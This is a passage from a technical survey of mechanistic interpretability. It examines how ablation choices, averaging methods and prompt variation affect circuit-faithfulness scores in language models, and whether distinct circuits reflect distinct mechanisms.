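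For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the model's logit difference remained when they replaced the heads outside the circuit with position-specific means. But they had described the circuit as a set of edges. Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives from it, whereas replacing an edge changes the input of only one. A test on whole heads therefore leaves all connections between the circuit's own heads intact, including those that are not in the circuit. Miller and colleagues found these effects:

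| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing one average by the other | Much higher |

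The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. When the ablated edges are given mean values, the median score is well above 100%. This means the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the full model does, probably because the ablated edges weaken the answer on balance. The 87% result therefore depended on a test that left more of the model intact than the circuit contains.

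The same changes can affect another circuit differently. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that a small attention-only model uses to complete Python documentation. Taking the circuit's token positions into account lowered its score sharply instead of raising it. With edge ablation, replacing activations with their means gave a much better score than replacing them with resampled activations. A score from one kind of test therefore cannot be converted into a score from another by a simple correction.

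### A score of zero on sports facts

The largest reversal came from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays. A typical prompt gives Tiger Woods and golf as an example, followed by a question about Phil Simms. The model has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. The corrupted prompt names a player of a different sport.

When the rest of the model was ablated with resampled activations, the circuit gave the right sport on 0% of prompts, far less often than with mean activations. Miller and colleagues explain the zero by ablating the whole model. The fully ablated model is right about a third of the time with means, as expected from guessing among three sports, but never with resampled activations, because they all point to the other player's sport.

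The circuit therefore has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer, which is harder than supplying a missing answer. Accuracy also doesn't measure partial progress, so the circuit would still score 0% if it halved the wrong sport's lead on every prompt. Miller and colleagues add that the result does not refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

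The kind of ablation also changes the baseline in a scaled faithfulness score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, defines zero faithfulness as the model's score when every component is set to its mean. Suppose the full model is right on every sports prompt and a circuit is right on 60%. The circuit's faithfulness is (60 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 0.40, with a baseline of 33%, but 0.60 with a baseline of 0%.

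### The ablation as part of the task

To find out which kind of test gives the right circuit, Miller and colleagues used Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a program rather than trained. The algorithm each model runs is known because the program is known. One of these models outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

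One edge in this model, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit works only if it includes the edge. The two methods therefore give different circuits for the same model and prompts, and each circuit is correct for its own test.

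This difference affected an earlier benchmark. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits for two Tracr models by zero ablation but searched for them with three methods that use resampled activations. None of the methods recovered the circuits in full. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits to match resampling and adapted two of the methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

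Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name. Replacing activations with their position-specific means over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name is correct. The choice of prompts to average over matters as much as the kind of ablation, since an average over ordinary web text would contain little that is specific to names.

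This argument accounts for the sports circuit and the Tracr models, but not for every discrepancy. A researcher who averages over 100 prompts instead of seven still intends to study the same task, so if the score rises, the seven-prompt average was probably too noisy.

### Looking for a neutral replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose what replaces an ablated component. They distinguish two ways ablation can do harm: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion.

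Li and Janson's method replaces a component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage. If g(a) is the average divergence from the full model's predictions when the replacement is a, then a* minimises g. Any other replacement A that does not depend on the prompt, such as zero, the mean or an activation from a random prompt, has a divergence of E[g(A)], averaged over the values of A. This cannot be lower than g(a*). These replacements delete exactly as much information about the prompt as a* does, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

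For IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component's output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 18% as much as random resampling, 33% as much as using the mean, and 89% as much as using paired prompts with different names. Paired prompts may mislead the model less because they keep most of the sentence the same.

The kind of ablation also changes how close the hand-made IOI circuit comes to the best possible one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found had only 29% less divergence than the hand-made one. Under the other kinds they tested, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less.

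The best constant is by definition the one that does the least damage, so a lower divergence is not in itself evidence of a more accurate picture. Li and Janson also train the constants for each circuit on prompts from the task, so the constants can contain whatever these prompts have in common, such as the expectation that a name comes next. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as part of the task.

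Other researchers accept mean ablation as a compromise. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation yields much more complete circuits than activation patching. A stricter test, which draws replacement values from the whole range of the model's training text, was much harder to pass.

### Changing only the replacement value

When Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG, replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts or with ordinary means usually gave circuits that shared most of their edges. The table shows how the number of edges and the circuit error changed with each replacement.

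| Task | Model | Corrupted prompts | Means | Position-specific means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 edges, 0.11 | 20 edges, 0.12 | 21 edges, 0.14 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 edges, 0.65 | 5 edges, 0.67 | 8 edges, 0.77 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 edges, 0.69 | 7 edges, 0.72 | 6 edges, 0.82 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 edges, 0.20 | 28 edges, 0.19 | 33 edges, 0.41 |
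| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 edge, 0.06 | 1 edge, 0.07 | 1 edge, 0.08 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 edges, 0.80 | 26 edges, 0.75 | 25 edges, 0.69 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 edges, 0.75 | 24 edges, 0.73 | 22 edges, 0.73 |

In GPT-2 small, ablating with corrupted prompts and with ordinary means gave identical circuits with slightly different errors, so the ablation method seems to have changed in the test as well as in the search. The differences in error are too small to mean much. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the dataset, the error of the IOI circuit typically varied by about 0.03, as much as the whole range in the first row.

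Of the Llama rows, only Greater-Than starts from a fairly low error. Using position-specific means raises its error by far more than the roughly 0.02 that resampling the data typically changes the error.

Méloux and colleagues report zero ablation only for the agreement task in GPT-2 small. The circuit again has one edge, and its error is 0.00. A model with all but one of its 32,491 edges set to zero seems unlikely to match the full model on every prompt, so this result is more likely a quirk of the test than a one-edge mechanism. The table as a whole is weak evidence about circuits large enough to perform a task, whether or not the replacement value seems to matter.

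Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits of hundreds or thousands of edges for copying words, each found using words from one frequency band. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from corrupted prompts, circuits did slightly better on words from their own band than circuits found on other bands did, in all five models. With position-specific means, this advantage was not statistically significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. They conclude that the advantage came from the replacement activations and not from specialised circuits.

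The mean-ablation test is better evidence for that conclusion because the circuits still had accuracies of 14% to 68%, so a difference between the two kinds could show up. When the researchers set edges to zero in the three larger models, accuracy fell to 0.5% or less, so neither kind of circuit could do much better than the other.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which retrains models slightly so that smaller circuits can perform a task, also reports large effects. It uses corrupted prompts to find and test circuits. When Senthil Kumar switched to mean activations, circuits for Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits in models without retraining were similarly sensitive if they left out a comparable share of edges. Those that withstood the change generally kept most of the edges, which suggests that the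 choice of replacement matters more when the test replaces more of the model.

That would explain why the choice of ablation method hardly matters in some experiments that remove only a few heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. When the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the model gave the ordinary sum on every prompt, whether they used zeros, means or a replacement tailored to each prompt.

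Removing only a few heads does not guarantee a reliable result, though. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small to find the backup heads for IOI. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ablating one head at a time gave rankings that scored from 0.60, when zeros replaced the head's output, to 0.75, when means did. A ranking that accounts for the loss of other heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements. For finding backup heads, the ablation method therefore matters less than whether the experiment accounts for the loss of other heads.

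### How one prompt can have an unfaithfulness of 80

Even with a fixed kind of ablation, a circuit's faithfulness varies widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts on which the IOI circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so it can be very large when the model barely prefers the right name. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%.

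Wu and colleagues examined this spread using the change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts. Let Q be this change in the full model and Q_C the change when only the circuit responds to the clean prompt. Their measure, unfaithfulness, is zero for a perfect circuit:

U = |1 − Q_C / Q| = |Q_C − Q| / |Q|

One example is a subject-verb agreement prompt of the form "The [nouns] from the [nouns]" in GPT-2 small. The circuit with 31 edges has an unfaithfulness of 0.267. Unfaithfulness rises to about 80 in larger circuits, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the model.

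The contrast on this prompt must be weak. The metric is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 therefore requires a Q of no more than 2/80, or 0.025. By comparison, the average change for agreement in GPT-2 small is 0.32, from Hanna and colleagues' figures. If Q were 0.001, a difference of 0.08 between the circuit and the model would give an unfaithfulness of 80.

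The low value at 31 edges may have been luck. A small circuit can compute something different from the model and happen to give the same output on one prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a pessimistic unfaithfulness, which is the highest unfaithfulness at the current circuit size or any larger size they tested. This value cannot rise as the circuit grows, so a lucky match no longer makes a small circuit look good.

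### Strong edges change most

This spread remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. It therefore can't come only from averaging scores over different prompts, which produces a circuit that fits some prompts better than others. Unfaithfulness was highest on prompts with a small Q, but the absolute difference |Q_C − Q| was usually smaller on those prompts. The worst ratios thus tend to come from prompts where the circuit's output is fairly close to the model's.

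A small denominator does not fully explain this pattern, because the ratio would stay the same if every edge's contribution shrank in proportion to Q. Wu and colleagues found that, between prompts from the same template, the contributions of the strongest edges change a great deal with Q and those of the weak edges change much less. They call this selective contribution scaling.

Here is an invented example, in which the circuit contains only the strong edges:

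| Prompt | Strong edges | Weak edges | Q | Absolute difference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Weak contrast | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

On the second prompt, the circuit is closer to the model in absolute terms, but its unfaithfulness is more than five times as high. This is because the weak edges outside the circuit make up half of a small total on that prompt, compared with a tenth of a large total on the first.

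Wu and colleagues checked each step of this explanation in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on IOI, Greater-Than and agreement. On prompts with a smaller Q, the edge scores were spread more evenly. A circuit of a given size then captured a smaller share of the total score and had higher unfaithfulness. These trends held for most templates, though not all were statistically significant. On Greater-Than, the absolute difference first rose with Q and then fell. Wu and colleagues left out the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of Q for this comparison, so the evidence for that trend is weaker there.

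### How much of the spread is harmless?

Wu and colleagues call the variation "largely benign" because extreme values usually reflect the division by Q rather than a large error in the circuit. This explanation is convincing for the very high ratios, but missing weak edges alone cannot produce them. If the edges outside the circuit only add to the same answer, Q_C lies between 0 and Q, and unfaithfulness cannot exceed 1. To reach 80, the circuit must overshoot the model or move far in the wrong direction. That can happen if large effects of opposite sign cancel in the full model and the circuit contains only some of them. Such a circuit lacks something the model uses, even if its output differs little from the model's in absolute terms.

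The averaging method determines how much such prompts count. Suppose Q is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, in units of logit difference, while the circuit's changes are 3.6 and 1.1. The faithfulness scores are then 0.9 and 11, which average 5.95. Dividing the circuit's total change by the model's total change instead gives 4.7/4.1, or about 1.15.

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of totals because it gives little weight to prompts with a weak contrast. It also matches how discovery methods sum edge scores across prompts. Miller and colleagues worry that opposite errors on different prompts can cancel in this ratio. Both points are valid, and reporting each prompt's absolute difference alongside the ratio would address them.

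Some failures on single prompts are real. A weak contrast cannot explain the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the IOI circuit, because they used KL divergence, which does not divide by the model's change in output.

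## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Researchers disagree about what these differences between circuits mean. Some think that if different templates yield different circuits, the model has several algorithms for the same task. Rai and colleagues lean toward this view because many of the circuits they found fail on other versions of a task. They also cite work in which models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, or recall a fact by adding up contributions from independent mechanisms. Franco and colleagues reached a similar view of GPT-2 small because its heads receive different signals under the two name orders.

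On the other reading, a model contains many subgraphs that can do the same job, and a discovery method returns one of them. New prompts can change which one it returns even if the model computes the answer exactly as before. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, where the circuits for different inputs have different edges without a matching difference in what they compute.

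### Copying rare and common words

Their main experiment, the copying task, changes the words in a prompt but keeps its form. Each prompt has five words, a sixth that will be the answer, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. In four conditions, the words come from a single frequency band, with midpoints from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of training data. A fifth condition, the control, mixes the bands. Three sets of prompts per condition, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, give 75 circuits.

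These circuits look specialised when compared by their edges. Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words are bigger than those for common words. In the largest model, circuits average 2,567 edges for the rarest band and 2,024 for the most common. The share of edges common to all five conditions also falls as models grow.

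To see whether the other edges serve particular words, Bayat Makou and colleagues start from this common core, add edges from one condition's circuit and measure the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the circuit's own condition)

A value of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only where the researchers found them.

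| Parameters | Edges common to all five conditions | Circuit accuracy kept by those edges alone | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 73.7% | 71.4% | 0.81 |
| 160 million | 50.7% | 66.9% | 0.93 |
| 410 million | 36.4% | 53.3% | 0.96 |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 44.7% | 0.94 |
| 1.4 billion | 27.2% | 13.7% | 0.97 |

The added edges raise accuracy on other conditions almost as much as on their own, while an equal number of random edges adds only one to three percentage points. In every model, the gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the test apparently adds every edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share. In effect, it tests whether whole circuits transfer, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band.

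Transfer also depends on direction, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands are right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, compared with an average of 90.7% for the native circuits. Circuits for the two more common bands are right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, compared with 82.9% for the native circuits. Under a criterion like that of Rai and colleagues, this would probably count as one-way transfer, so the two sides disagree partly because they score the same pattern differently. The circuits for rarer words are also about a fifth larger, so they may transfer better simply because they contain more of the components required for every prompt.

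Edges found in at least three of the five conditions give better evidence of a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, these edges close at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuits. Edges found in only one condition have an accuracy of 0% by themselves, and only 1% to 2% of them appear in all three repetitions of the search. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band also differ a great deal. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appear in all three repetitions, yet each circuit is about as accurate on another repetition's prompts as on its own.

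### Swapping internal states

Two circuits could be equally accurate but reach the answer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also ran an interchange test on the full model instead of on circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band into a run on a prompt from another band. If the model's internal states are compatible across the two bands, it should give the first prompt's answer.

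At the layer where swapping worked best, swaps transferred the answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the first three layers, swaps within a band never transferred the answer, so the result depends on where the swap happens.

However, the best layer is the last one in the three smaller models and a late one in the other two. By then the stream at the last token may already contain the finished answer, and copying it would work regardless of how the model found it. The test is good evidence that the model represents answers in the same form for all bands, but weaker evidence that it finds them in the same way.

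The model does process rare words differently in one respect, settling on a prediction at a later layer than it does for common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this by converting the residual stream at each layer into a prediction. In the largest model, the delay was about 29% of the model's depth. The extracted circuits show nearly the same delay as the full models, so one circuit can settle on its predictions at different layers for two kinds of input.

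### Selected edges or whole components

Whether a shared core looks sufficient depends on which edges keep their normal values during the test. An edge-level test preserves only the selected edges, while a source-level test preserves all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. If a circuit contains only one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, the source-level test keeps the other 199 as well.

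The core common to all five conditions has an accuracy of 12% to 62% in an edge-level test and 51% to 99% in a source-level test. The gap between the tests grows from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A source-level test could therefore make a core look almost complete when the model also needs one of several possible sets of additional edges.

These figures are for an incomplete core, so they don't show that published circuits are typically off by 85 points. The effect can also be in the opposite direction, as it was when Miller and colleagues retested the 2022 IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of whole heads.

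### A task with two known mechanisms

To check that the test can find specialised circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines which one the model must use. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the earlier tokens and answer from a table it memorised in training.

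They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer and memorised answers on the MLP blocks there. The researchers then searched for circuits in these six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

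Guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%, so there is almost no transfer between the rules. Edges specific to one rule have a transfer efficiency of −0.06 for the other. The method can therefore distinguish mechanisms that rely on different kinds of components. This control doesn't show that it would distinguish mechanisms that share most of their components, which is the more likely case when someone rewords an IOI prompt.

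Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". They again varied noun frequency and extracted 75 circuits. For the three frequency bands with nouns of matching length, transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from the same band. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

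In one model, with 410 million parameters, circuits kept a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 percentage points when tested on their own band. Rare words no longer led to consistently larger circuits, and the better direction of transfer reversed in four of the five models. Circuit size is therefore a plausible reason for the one-way pattern in the copying task. The replication did not include the interchange test, so the evidence on agreement is limited to edges and transfer.

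### Where the copying experiment falls short

The most important limit is that the circuits don't distinguish between token positions. Suppose the model uses an edge at the first repeated word when the words are rare and at the last repeated word when they are common. Both circuits would then include that edge at every position, so each would work on the other's prompts. Circuits that specify positions might not. Bayat Makou and colleagues found only small differences in where shared edges have their effect, but they did not test whether circuits that specify positions work on each other's prompts.

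They also did not look for specialised features inside a component, and their test could miss an advantage of less than one to three percentage points. Circuits found with a second method, EAP-IG, also had no consistent advantage on their own band. But at the same size as ACDC's circuits, these circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy.

Above all for the question of templates, word frequency is a mild change. Every prompt had the same form, and the same copying rule applied at the same positions. The closest thing to a new template was a version without the ten unrelated words, which they tried in the model with 160 million parameters. They report a transfer efficiency of 96.7% between the two versions, but this again averages a gain and a loss:

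| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The circuit found on standard prompts outperforms the short-prompt circuit on short prompts, but the short-prompt circuit falls 12 points short on standard prompts. The experiment supports the claim that different edges don't establish different mechanisms, but it is much weaker evidence that all templates share one mechanism.

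### How one mechanism can yield many circuits

A single mechanism can produce different circuits if it is redundant. For example, suppose six edges in a model each add 1 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The full difference is 6, and any three of the edges give a difference of 3, so the right name still has the higher logit. There are 20 such three-edge circuits, all perfectly accurate, and some pairs share no edges. Yet each circuit is half of the model's only mechanism, which is the sum of all six edges.

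Slight differences between prompts can change which of these edges pruning keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by ranking edges with EAP-IG. Of the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition, 59% to 84% ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges in the common core. Edges found in only one condition thus tend to be borderline cases.

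The backup heads in IOI, which take over when the regular Name Movers are disabled, are another kind of redundancy. A circuit that contained the backup heads but not the regular ones might still pass a faithfulness test, because the test disables the regular heads, but it would describe a route the model rarely uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2023, when McGrath and colleagues saw other attention heads contribute more after one was ablated and called this the hydra effect.

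Researchers can count the possible explanations of how a very small network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on simple logical functions and tested every candidate circuit they could. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly.

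Each circuit could also have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. Both readings fit the neuron's activations, but they lead to different accounts of later steps. Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations for each of the 85 circuits.

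Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. The absolute counts are weak evidence about language models. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, which makes it easy for a circuit to match the network, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by one edge that doesn't affect the output. Still, the result shows that more than one circuit can match a network's behaviour perfectly, and that more than one algorithm can describe the same circuit.

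### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, went looking for very different circuits in GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, and the sigmoid σ(lₑ) turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely the edge is to stay. After finding a first circuit R, they repeated the search with an extra penalty:

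overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. The penalty makes it costly to reuse edges from R. All edges outside the circuit carry zeros, a strict condition under which they call the circuit a sheaf.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits for IOI, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both gave the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. On eight other benchmark tasks, the circuits in each pair were at least 91% accurate and had a Jaccard index of 0.11 or less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid options. They also argue that the alternatives are active in normal operation, which would distinguish them from backup heads.

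The low overlap is somewhat misleading, because the index counts every edge equally. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and these two share 96. When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, whereas none would be expected to by chance. Those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name on more than 90% of prompts. The circuits therefore share a small but effective set of edges, much as they do in the copying task.

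They narrowed the core from the 11 edges to three, which form a path from the token embeddings through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. This path alone gives the right answer on 86.7% of prompts. It may use a shortcut, lowering the logit of whichever name occurs more often. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. With all other edges set to zero, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so John's logit would fall further. If this is right, the path would fail on DoubleIO prompts, where both names occur twice, and it would not explain how the full model usually identifies Mary as the answer.

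Without the three edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for IOI as a whole. It did find good ones for ABBA and BABA prompts separately, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that no component is indispensable. But separating the name orders makes the task much easier, because the right answer is always the first name in an ABBA prompt and the second in a BABA prompt. A circuit can therefore succeed using position alone, without detecting which name repeats.

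Part of the variety in IOI circuits also comes from accepting any subgraph that picks the right one of two names. Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, to find circuits under two criteria. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when only the right answer was required, but the lowest index was 0.340 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

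Chen and colleagues also prove that, under simplified conditions, different circuits with the same behaviour must exist. They assume that the effects of edges roughly add up and that the right answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The number of possible sets of edges grows so quickly that some sets with little overlap must have nearly the same total effect. This result is a larger version of the six-edge example, and it is equally compatible with a single mechanism spread over many edges.

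### Circuits that get different prompts right

If circuits are interchangeable, one might expect them to make the same mistakes. Mahale tested this as part of *Explanation Multiplicity*, the August 2026 study that compares different ways of analysing IOI in GPT-2 small. The circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. To correct for agreement by chance, the study uses Cohen's kappa:

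κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated and cannot be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The median pair of circuits also shared only 4% of its edges.

The design makes this conclusion doubtful. The study planned 18,480 analyses, but one of its seven discovery objectives failed to run, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the selection rule. More than half of the remaining 7,561 circuits were selected by how much damage their removal does, a criterion that a circuit can meet without being able to do the task. A third have only 10 edges. Average accuracy at the smallest circuit sizes is close to 50%, which is chance, and two circuits that perform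 at chance will disagree regardless of how the model does the task.

Size also affects the overlap. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the index for a pair at these two extremes is at most 0.001. Such pairs make up about 18% of all pairs. Many pairs also differ in their ablation or corrupted prompts, which can change what a circuit explains.

Kappa stays below 0.05 even for large circuits, which reach 95% accuracy. But the random seed determines which prompts are used for each circuit, and Mahale does not specify whether both circuits in a pair were scored on the same prompts. With five seeds, about four in five pairs come from different samples. If the study matched the prompts in two samples by their order, kappa would be close to zero for those pairs even if the circuits were identical.

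Circuits can also transfer well despite a low kappa. In the copying task, circuits from the same band had a kappa near zero, although their accuracy carried over almost perfectly from one set of prompts to another. Their rare errors may fall on borderline prompts, where a small change can make the answer right or wrong. Circuits that are "interchangeable" in accuracy may therefore still give different answers to some prompts.

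Mahale's evidence better supports a different claim, that reasonable analyses can lead to contradictory reports. The most common description, from 41.1% of analyses, was a large circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was a small circuit mainly in late layers. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not yet taken place.

### What would tell the two readings apart

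If a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, three things should be true. The circuits for the two kinds should differ more than circuits found by repeating the search on the same prompts. Each circuit should fail on the other kind of prompt, while a circuit of the same size found for that kind succeeds under the same type of corruption and ablation. Swapping an intermediate state between the two kinds of prompt, before the model has worked out the answer, should also fail, while the same swap between prompts of one kind succeeds.

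All three are necessary because each has an innocent explanation. Redundancy can produce different edges. A poor discovery method can produce a failed transfer. A failed swap may mean only that the model runs the same algorithm but encodes its intermediate results differently. Here is how the main findings compare:

| Comparison | More different than repeats? | Transfer fails both ways? | Swapped states fail? |
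|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words in the copying task | Slightly | No | No, but tested late in the model |
| Copying and memorised answers in the trained control | Yes | Yes | Not tested, but ablation separates them |
| Agreement templates in GPT-2 small | Yes, two distinct groups | Not tested | Not tested |
| ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2 small | Yes, two distinct groups | Not tested on these circuits | Not tested |
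| IOI with names and with "Person X" | Probably | Yes | Not tested |
| First and eighth box in a list | Yes | No, only one way | Partly tested |

The circuits for the agreement templates show the most striking structural difference, but no functional test has compared them. The noun's position could explain why the templates fall into two groups. Even if a transfer between the groups failed, both might use the same mechanism, with one group needing an extra step to carry the noun's number forward.

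The evidence for different mechanisms is stronger for name order in GPT-2 small, because head 9.9 receives different signals in the two typical circuits. But this doesn't show that a signal from one circuit would fail in the other. To test that, one could insert the output of the S-Inhibition Heads from an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt and check whether head 9.9 then attends to the name that the ABBA signal favours. If it did, both orders would share at least that step. In Rai and colleagues' transfer tests, the only pair of IOI variants in GPT-2 small that failed in both directions was the one with names and letters, so name order alone may not separate the circuits completely.

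Replacing names with letters is therefore the change most likely to involve a separate mechanism. A swap between a name prompt and a letter prompt could show whether the model still tracks which person appeared twice. If it does, the two versions might differ only in how the model retrieves the answer.

By swapping states, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use several mechanisms at once for entity binding, in proportions that depend on the item's place in the list. A change in those proportions may therefore explain why transfer between the first and eighth boxes works in only one direction. If so, the model has several mechanisms for the task, but not a separate one for each version of the prompt.

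## Should a circuit describe one prompt, a group of prompts or a whole task?

If a model uses several mechanisms for one task, a circuit found on all the prompts together may blend them. Some researchers therefore look for a circuit for a single prompt, or for a group of prompts that the model seems to process similarly. Each choice supports a different claim and has its own drawbacks.

| Circuit for | What it can explain | Main cost |
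|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Why the model gave this answer | Noisy edge scores, and no second copy of the prompt for testing |
| A group of prompts | How the model handles prompts with similar edge scores | Fewer prompts per circuit, and groups that someone has to interpret |
| A whole task | What the model relies on across the prompts in the dataset | Possible mixing of mechanisms |

### One prompt at a time

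In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) argue for circuits that explain a single answer. A doctor who asks a model whether a patient needs surgery wants to know what led to that answer, and a general circuit for medical questions may not help. Franco and colleagues also trace prompts separately, using ACC++ on IOI sentences. Wu and Barez extend the idea to ordinary exam questions, including those in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark.

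The usual faithfulness formula is erratic on single prompts, so they replace it. Let m be the circuit's score on the prompt, b the full model's score, and b′ the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. Their measure, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), is

NDF = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

NDF runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a circuit equally for scoring too high or too low. On one marketing question, b is −0.04, b′ is −0.16 and m is 0.10. The usual formula gives about 2.2, while NDF gives 0 because the circuit's score is further from the model's than the corrupted prompt's score is.

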